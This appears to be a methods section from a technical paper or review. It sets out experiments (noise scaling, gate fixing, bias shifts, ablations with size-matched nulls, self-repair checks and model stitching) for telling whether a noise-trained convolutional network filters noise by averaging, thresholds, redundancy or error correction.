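Tripling the noise triples a linear filter's output error, but raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies B's error by about 55. B's error stays close to zero at first and then rises steeply, which indicates a threshold.

To measure the curve, an experimenter shows the network one image with many samples of noise and computes the standard deviation of each unit's output. A few dozen samples are enough to tell a standard deviation of 0.067 from one of 0.2. Detecting rare leaks takes far more data. At a leak rate of 0.13%, a single unit would probably show no leak in 100 samples, but a channel with 224 by 224 units would average nearly 70 leaks per noisy image.

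Two common ways of adding noise spoil this test. Blending an image with noise, as Jang and colleagues did, changes the signal and the noise together. Many programs clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after adding noise. On a black patch, this removes the negative half of the noise, so clipping causes part of the threshold that the network appears to have.

Error correction by rounding gives a similarly steep curve. An experimenter can tell rounding from thresholding by disturbing a feature that is present. If an activation should be 1 and the disturbance lowers it to 0.8, a rounding step restores it to 1, while a threshold unit that is already on passes on the full loss of 0.2.

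### Correlating the noise across pixels

This test keeps the noise in each pixel equally strong but makes neighbouring pixels more alike. If the correlation between any two of A's pixels is r, its output noise is

0.2 × √(1/9 + 8r/9),

which rises from 0.067 at r = 0 to 0.149 at r = 0.5 and 0.2 at r = 1. B's leak rate stays at 0.13% throughout, and C's noise stays at 0.2. The test therefore also separates averaging over pixels from copying one of them.

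For other kernels, the experimenter should calculate each prediction from kᵀΣk before running the test. An edge detector, for example, can filter out noise better as the correlation rises.

The experiment has to measure the proposed filter directly, because accuracy could fall even if the first layer's thresholds still worked exactly as predicted. Strongly correlated noise forms blobs that later layers may misclassify as parts of an object.

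### Holding the gates fixed

An experimenter can keep a ReLU network linear by recording which units are on for the clean image and holding that pattern fixed when the noisy image passes through. If a unit's summed input, including its bias, is z for the clean image and z′ for the noisy one, its output for the noisy image is z′ when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Max pooling must also use the same positions it selected for the clean image.

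Fixing the gates means holding each ReLU on or off as it would be for the clean image, which the network normally never has. This leaves a linear filter's output noise unchanged, but it does not disable a threshold. On an all-0 patch, every gate in B is closed, so fixing the gates reduces the output noise to zero at any noise level. If fixing the gates reduces the noise, the difference is the noise that passed through gates that are closed for the clean image. If it increases the noise, the switching was removing some, as any ReLU does near zero by cutting off negative values.

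To measure what the closed gates block, a second run can let the noise past them. Each unit then outputs

ReLU(z) + (z′ − z).

The first term is the clean response, and the second is the full change that the noise makes to the unit's total. On clean images z′ equals z, so the network behaves normally. In B, using z′ raises the noise on an all-0 patch from 0.001 to 0.067, the value for averaging alone. A has no gates, so it doesn't change.

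A related experiment shows that changing one layer at a time can hide an effect. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied an image classifier that combines attention with *Mamba mixers*, layers that carry information from patch to patch using settings computed from the image. They replaced those settings with fixed averages. Doing this in any one mixer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points, but doing it in all six at once lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, about one and a half times the sum of the separate losses.

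Another experiment checked that the method could detect a dependence on changing settings. A small Mamba language model can copy a random sequence it has just read, a task that requires changing settings. Fixing the settings reduced its copying accuracy from 19% to between 0 and 2.5%. A fixed-gate test needs a similar positive control, such as a network with a hand-built gate whose contribution is known.

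### Shifting the biases

Adding a constant to a linear unit's bias shifts its output but doesn't change the noise. In a threshold unit, it changes how much noise leaks through. If B's bias rises from −0.6 to −0.2, the leak rate at a noise of 0.2 rises from 0.13% to 15.9%, and the output noise from 0.001 to 0.017. The clean response to an all-1 patch also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, so the noise relative to this response is about nine times as large as before.

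Raising and lowering the threshold in several steps is more informative than making a single large change. At each step, the measured leak rate should match 1 − Φ(t/s) for the new threshold t. When Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues set every bias in their denoiser to zero, they tested only one point on this curve.

A bias shift also changes the average input to the next layer, and that change alone may make the next layer fail. To correct for this, the experimenter can measure the change on clean images and subtract its effect from the next layer's biases. As a control, the experimenter can apply the same shifts with random signs, which should do less harm under noise than the planned shifts.

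### Removing units, singly and in groups

Suppose ten copies of a unit each contribute 0.1 to a unit in the next layer, which responds only if the total is above 0.5. Removing four copies leaves 0.6, so the next unit still responds, but removing six leaves 0.4, and it stops. If units are redundant, then, removing one should do little harm, and the harm should increase sharply as larger groups are removed. Ten different detectors that support the same conclusion would give the same pattern, so this test can show that units share information, but not that they are identical.

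It also doesn't show whether the group reduces noise. To test that, the experimenter can remove half the units and double the outgoing weights of the rest, which keeps the total signal about the same. The output noise then rises by a factor of √2 if the units' errors are independent, but stays the same if the units only repeat the same noisy pixels, as in C.

Removing kernels from a network gives evidence that they filter noise only if it hurts performance on noisy images more than on clean ones. When Cheney and colleagues removed 30% of AlexNet's first-layer kernels, its performance on ordinary photographs fell by more than 70%. A network damaged that badly would fail on noisy photographs too, whether or not the missing kernels had been filtering noise.

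### Adding noise to hidden units

Adding independent noise to the hidden units distinguishes redundancy from averaging over pixels. In C, the nine copies reduce this noise to a third. A computes its average within one unit, so noise added to that unit's output passes through in full. B reduces noise added after its ReLUs to a third, and on an all-0 patch it blocks nearly all noise added before them. The prediction therefore has to include where the noise is added.

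A network can also resist noise of a fixed size by making its activations larger. *Walking Noise* (2022) injected noise into one layer at a time and found that networks trained with this noise became much more robust, especially in layers with trainable weights. Those layers could produce much larger activations, which made the noise smaller by comparison. A redundant network and one with large activations may therefore get the same robustness score.

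Noise proportional to each unit's activity avoids this problem. If every hidden output xⱼ gets an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance m², the variance of a weighted sum is m²Σ(wⱼxⱼ)², a formula that Kolesnikov and Semenova also derive. Dividing m² times the squared clean sum by this variance gives

(Σwⱼxⱼ)² / Σ(wⱼxⱼ)².

This is an effective number of contributing units. It is 9 for nine equal contributions, close to 1 if a single unit dominates, and below 1 if large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves it unchanged.

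### The predictions side by side

The table lists the result to expect from each mechanism when it works alone. For thresholds, the feature is absent unless otherwise noted. For error correction, each test starts with noise weak enough for rounding to work.

| Test | Averaging over pixels | Redundant copies | Threshold | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the pixel noise | Error grows in proportion | Error grows in proportion | Near zero, then climbs | Near zero, then climbs |
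| Correlate the pixel noise | Error grows for a smoothing kernel | No change | Leak rate unchanged | Depends on the noise reaching the layer |
| Fix the gates from the clean image | No change | No change | Leaks disappear | Failures at strong noise disappear |
| Let noise past the gates | No change | No change | Noise returns | Noise returns |
| Shift the biases | Noise unchanged | Noise unchanged | Leak rate changes | Restored value or switching point moves |
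| Remove units | Noise rises as fewer pixels remain | One does little, a group does much | Noise from that channel stops, but so does its signal | Correction fails for the features they serve |
| Add independent noise to hidden units | Little reduction | Noise falls with the number of copies | Blocked if it enters before the ReLU | Removed if weak |
| Weaken a feature that is present | Loss passes in proportion | Loss passes if all copies share it | Loss passes in full | Feature recovers |

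Rounding units with ReLUs combine gates and biases, so error correction resembles a threshold in many rows. The exponent test is another way to look for error correction in a large network whose feature directions are unknown.

### When several mechanisms work together

B combines a threshold with averaging, and most real filters probably mix mechanisms too. An experimenter can measure each part's contribution by disabling the parts separately and together. These are B's results on an all-0 patch with a noise of 0.6. "One pixel" means the detector reads a single pixel instead of nine.

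| | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold working | 0.052 | 0.157 |
| Noise let past the threshold | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Disabling the threshold adds 0.148 to the noise, disabling the averaging adds 0.105, and disabling both adds 0.548, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect is this large because the two reductions multiply, not because either mechanism compensates when the other is disabled. The threshold cuts the noise by a factor of 3.8 with or without the averaging, and the averaging cuts it by a factor of 3 with or without the threshold.

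When filters work one after the other, their effects multiply, so the results should be compared as ratios or logarithms. Two mechanisms truly interact only if removing one changes the factor by which the other reduces noise. The noise at a chosen layer is a better measure for this comparison than accuracy, which hides gains near the top because it can't exceed 100%.

### Removals that leave the normal range

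Setting a unit to zero can push it far outside the values it normally takes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with a scale λ. They take a unit's activity a on one input and a′ on a matched input of the opposite class. Replacing the activity with v corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a),

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. The original activity has λ = 1, the midpoint 0 and the opposite activity −1.

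For example, if a unit's two activities are 5 and 3, and these count as doses of 1 and −1, then zero is a dose of −4. Setting the unit to zero removes its information about the class, but also pushes its activity well below both values. In the language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, responses followed nearly straight lines between doses of −1 and 1 but levelled off further out. For a noise filter, a natural pair would be the same image with and without noise. An experimenter could then move each activation in steps from its noisy value to its clean one.

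Two other common replacements keep a unit's activity closer to normal. *Mean ablation* sets the unit to its average over many images. *Resample ablation* gives it the value it had on another image, which is normal for that unit but may not fit the rest of the layer. The typical change from resampling is √2 times as large as from mean ablation. If the unit's activity has variance v across images, mean ablation removes a deviation of variance v, while the difference between its values on two unrelated images has variance 2v.

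Even a moderate change can do harm because the network is fragile at that point, rather than because it needed the missing information. To tell these causes apart, Kousar and Zia compared each mean ablation with a *size-matched null*. They calculated the change that the ablation would make, shuffled it across channels and added the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and is made at the same place, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed.

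In the smallest MambaVision model, ordinary ablation of the most important block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The shuffled change lowered it by 1.29 points, so the block's apparent importance came mostly from its position. In DeiT-Small, a transformer without Mamba mixers, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones, so the comparison can detect lost information.

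A few details affect how well this works:

- *Several shuffles.* With one shuffle, the first block of another transformer, Swin-T, seemed to have an information effect of 1.65 points. With ten, the estimate fell to 0.32.
- *Matching averages.* When Kousar and Zia enlarged MambaVision's images but kept the averages from the smaller ones, an information effect of 0.23 points disappeared. A test on noisy images should therefore take its averages from noisy images.
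- *ReLUs.* After a ReLU, a shuffled change can make activations negative, which never happens normally. In a convolutional network, it is safer to add the change before the ReLU and then check that it still has the same size afterwards.

On clean photographs, ablation did significantly more harm than shuffling in only one of the model's 12 blocks. With Gaussian noise in the images, the real and shuffled changes differed significantly in four blocks, and for three early Mamba mixers the real ablation lowered the score by up to 4.1 points more. Those mixers seem to compute something that matters more when the image is noisy. But the noisy test used 10,000 images and averages from clean ones. It also doesn't show whether the mixers remove noise or recognise objects in spite of it.

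### When other units make up for a removal

When researchers remove a unit, other units may change in a way that partly preserves the network's answer. This *self-repair* makes the removed unit look less important than it is, so a harmless removal doesn't prove that the unit had no function.

The evidence comes mainly from language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and found that later components often compensated. This self-repair was incomplete and varied a lot between heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) identified one cause in GPT-2 small, a head that suppresses a word when earlier parts of the model already predict it. If those parts stop predicting the word, the head stops suppressing it, which explained 39% of self-repair in one setting.

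Removing a component can also amplify the others if the network rescales each input's activity to a standard size, as transformers do. Batch normalisation doesn't have this effect because its constants are fixed, but later units in a convolutional network can still change their response when the removed component's input is missing.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a method for finding the units that compensate. It needs four measurements for each candidate unit u and removed group S:

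1. Run the intact network.
2. Remove only u and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove only S.
4. Remove S and u together, and measure how much the output changes compared with step 3.

The score is the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2. An irrelevant unit scores near zero because removing it changes little in either case. A unit that matters in both cases also scores near zero if its effect is the same with or without S. A backup scores high because removing it matters only once S is gone.

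Gong and colleagues tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensated. The new score ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just the amount of damage. The researchers then froze the heads the method had found, keeping their outputs at their original values, and the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

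The same kind of freezing can directly test whether backups compensate for a removed noise filter. The experimenter runs the intact network on each noisy image and records the suspected backups' outputs, then removes the proposed filter and holds the backups at the recorded values. If accuracy falls much further than it does without freezing, compensation had hidden part of the filter's importance.

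However, a network can appear to repair itself without a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many units that appear to repair a network were already opposing the missing signal while it was present. Suppose one unit contributes +5 to an answer, and a second always contributes −0.4 times the first, or −2, for a total of 3. Removing the first unit also brings the second's contribution to 0, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no unit has taken over the first unit's work.

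To test this, they changed the strength of the main signal in steps and measured the contribution E of each later unit. They fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal and γ is the strength and direction of the coupling. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 units had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal, and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. A backup that stayed idle until the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend instead.

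This casts some doubt on the term "dormant backup". If own = 1 and γ = −1, a unit contributes 0 while the signal is intact and 1 when it is neutral. Gong and colleagues' score compares only those two conditions, so it would identify this unit as a backup. Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line responses in seven of the ten heads they could test on the same name task. The score is still useful for finding hidden dependence, but only removing the proposed filter in steps can show whether the other units switch on or merely stop opposing it.

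Experiments that remove groups of units also need the shuffled control. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing all six attention layers caused a loss of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from removing each layer alone. Shuffled changes of the same size, aligned across layers in the same way, caused a loss of 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of their own single losses. Some of the extra damage would therefore come from changing the network in many places at once. For neighbouring pairs of layers, the aligned control reproduced most of the extra damage, so it is weak evidence of compensation when removing both layers does more damage than the two single removals added together.

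### A protocol for a noise-trained network

These tests work best in an order that starts with the whole network and ends with particular weights.

1. *Train the comparison.* Train several noise-trained networks and their clean-trained twins. Set aside images and noise samples for the final tests.
2. *Find the layers.* Use layer profiles to find where the noise shrinks relative to the signal. If noise training began from an existing classifier, also return one layer at a time to its earlier weights. A candidate layer is one where this costs accuracy on noisy images but not on clean ones. Then return groups of layers, since one may hide the effect of another.
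3. *State the filter.* Fold batch normalisation into the weights, choose the channels that seem to filter, and write down what they do. Calculate the expected noise at their output for several noise levels and correlations.
4. *Test the prediction.* Change the level and correlation of the noise, fix the gates and let noise past them, and shift the biases. Compare the results with the calculated values as well as with the twin.
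5. *Check the alternatives.* Add noise to the hidden units to test for redundancy, and disturb active features to test for error correction. Disable the mechanisms singly and together to find out how much each contributes.
6. *Remove the filter.* Change only the property that should filter the noise, and keep the response to clean images as close as possible to the original. Include shuffled changes of the same size, and check for compensation.
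7. *Insert the filter.* Put the same mechanism into the clean-trained twin and test whether it becomes more robust.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset trained layers to their starting values, one by one and in groups. To study noise, it is better to reset a layer to its weights from just before noise training, because resetting it to its random starting weights would also remove what it learned about objects.

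How to carry out step 6 depends on what the filter is. To remove averaging, the experimenter can replace each smooth kernel with one that reads fewer pixels, fitted to give nearly the same output on clean images. If the squared weights sum to 0.1 in the original kernel and 0.4 in the replacement, the standard deviation of the output noise should double when the noise is independent across pixels. To remove a threshold, the experimenter can let the noise past the gates without changing any weights.

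Suppose the twin classifies 40% of noisy images correctly and the noise-trained network 80%, while both get about 90% of clean images right. If removing the filter lowers the noise-trained network's accuracy to 50% on noisy images and leaves it at 89% on clean ones, 30 of its 40 extra points depended on the filter. If inserting the filter into the twin raises its accuracy on noisy images from 40% to 65%, the filter can supply 25 of those points by itself. The two numbers can differ because other changes in the noise-trained network may work only together with the filter.

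A failed insertion is harder to interpret than a failed removal because the twin's later layers never learned to use the inserted part. This may be why the hand-built thresholds in the MNIST study did not help. The two networks' channels may also differ in order or scale. These problems are smaller if the noise-trained network started from the twin's weights, since most channels should still correspond.

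Otherwise, the experimenter can train a small connecting layer between the two parts, a method called *model stitching*. But this layer can hide differences between the networks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) joined adversarially robust networks to ordinary ones. The networks appeared compatible on both clean and adversarial images by the usual measure, but a stricter test revealed differences. When testing for a noise filter, the experimenter should therefore train the connecting layer only on clean images, so that it can't learn to filter noise itself. Connecting a part from a second clean-trained network in the same way shows how much stitching alone changes the results.

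### How close published studies come

No published study seems to have done both halves of the decisive test on a filter found in the weights of a convolutional network trained with noise. Several studies have inserted something larger or less specific than such a filter.

*Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) comes closest to the insertion test. It subtracts the weights of a standard network from those of a network trained to handle one kind of image corruption, then adds the difference to the standard network. For VGG-16 on a collection of small photographs, the first five layers held more than 65% of the difference's total squared size, after adjustment for the size of each layer's weights. The paper therefore inserts only those layers by default, though a large change in the weights needn't have a large effect. Inserting all the changes in five layers at once can show that robustness is stored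 there, but not whether averaging, thresholds or something else produces it.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) takes the inserted weights from an earlier stage of the same network's training. It reports that early layers become robust to image corruptions in the first phase of ordinary training and later lose that robustness. Its method moves weights part of the way back to their early values, and the resulting networks were more robust than those from competing methods. This again suggests that early layers matter, but the method also stabilises those layers during training, so the result doesn't show the effect of transplanting one filter into an otherwise unchanged network.

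Architecture experiments isolate a mechanism better, although they retrain all the weights. Kim and colleagues compared max and average pooling in ResNet-50 with a third version that keeps one value from each block without comparing or averaging. The third version separates the benefit of averaging from the benefit of no longer choosing the maximum. The table gives accuracy on noisy test images.

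| Images | Maximum | One value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Only averaging helped on aircraft, while about half of the gain on cars came from dropping the maximum. This is good evidence that averaging at one known place can make a network more robust. But the researchers put the averaging there and trained the network with it in place, so the experiment doesn't show that noise training would produce the same filter in the weights.
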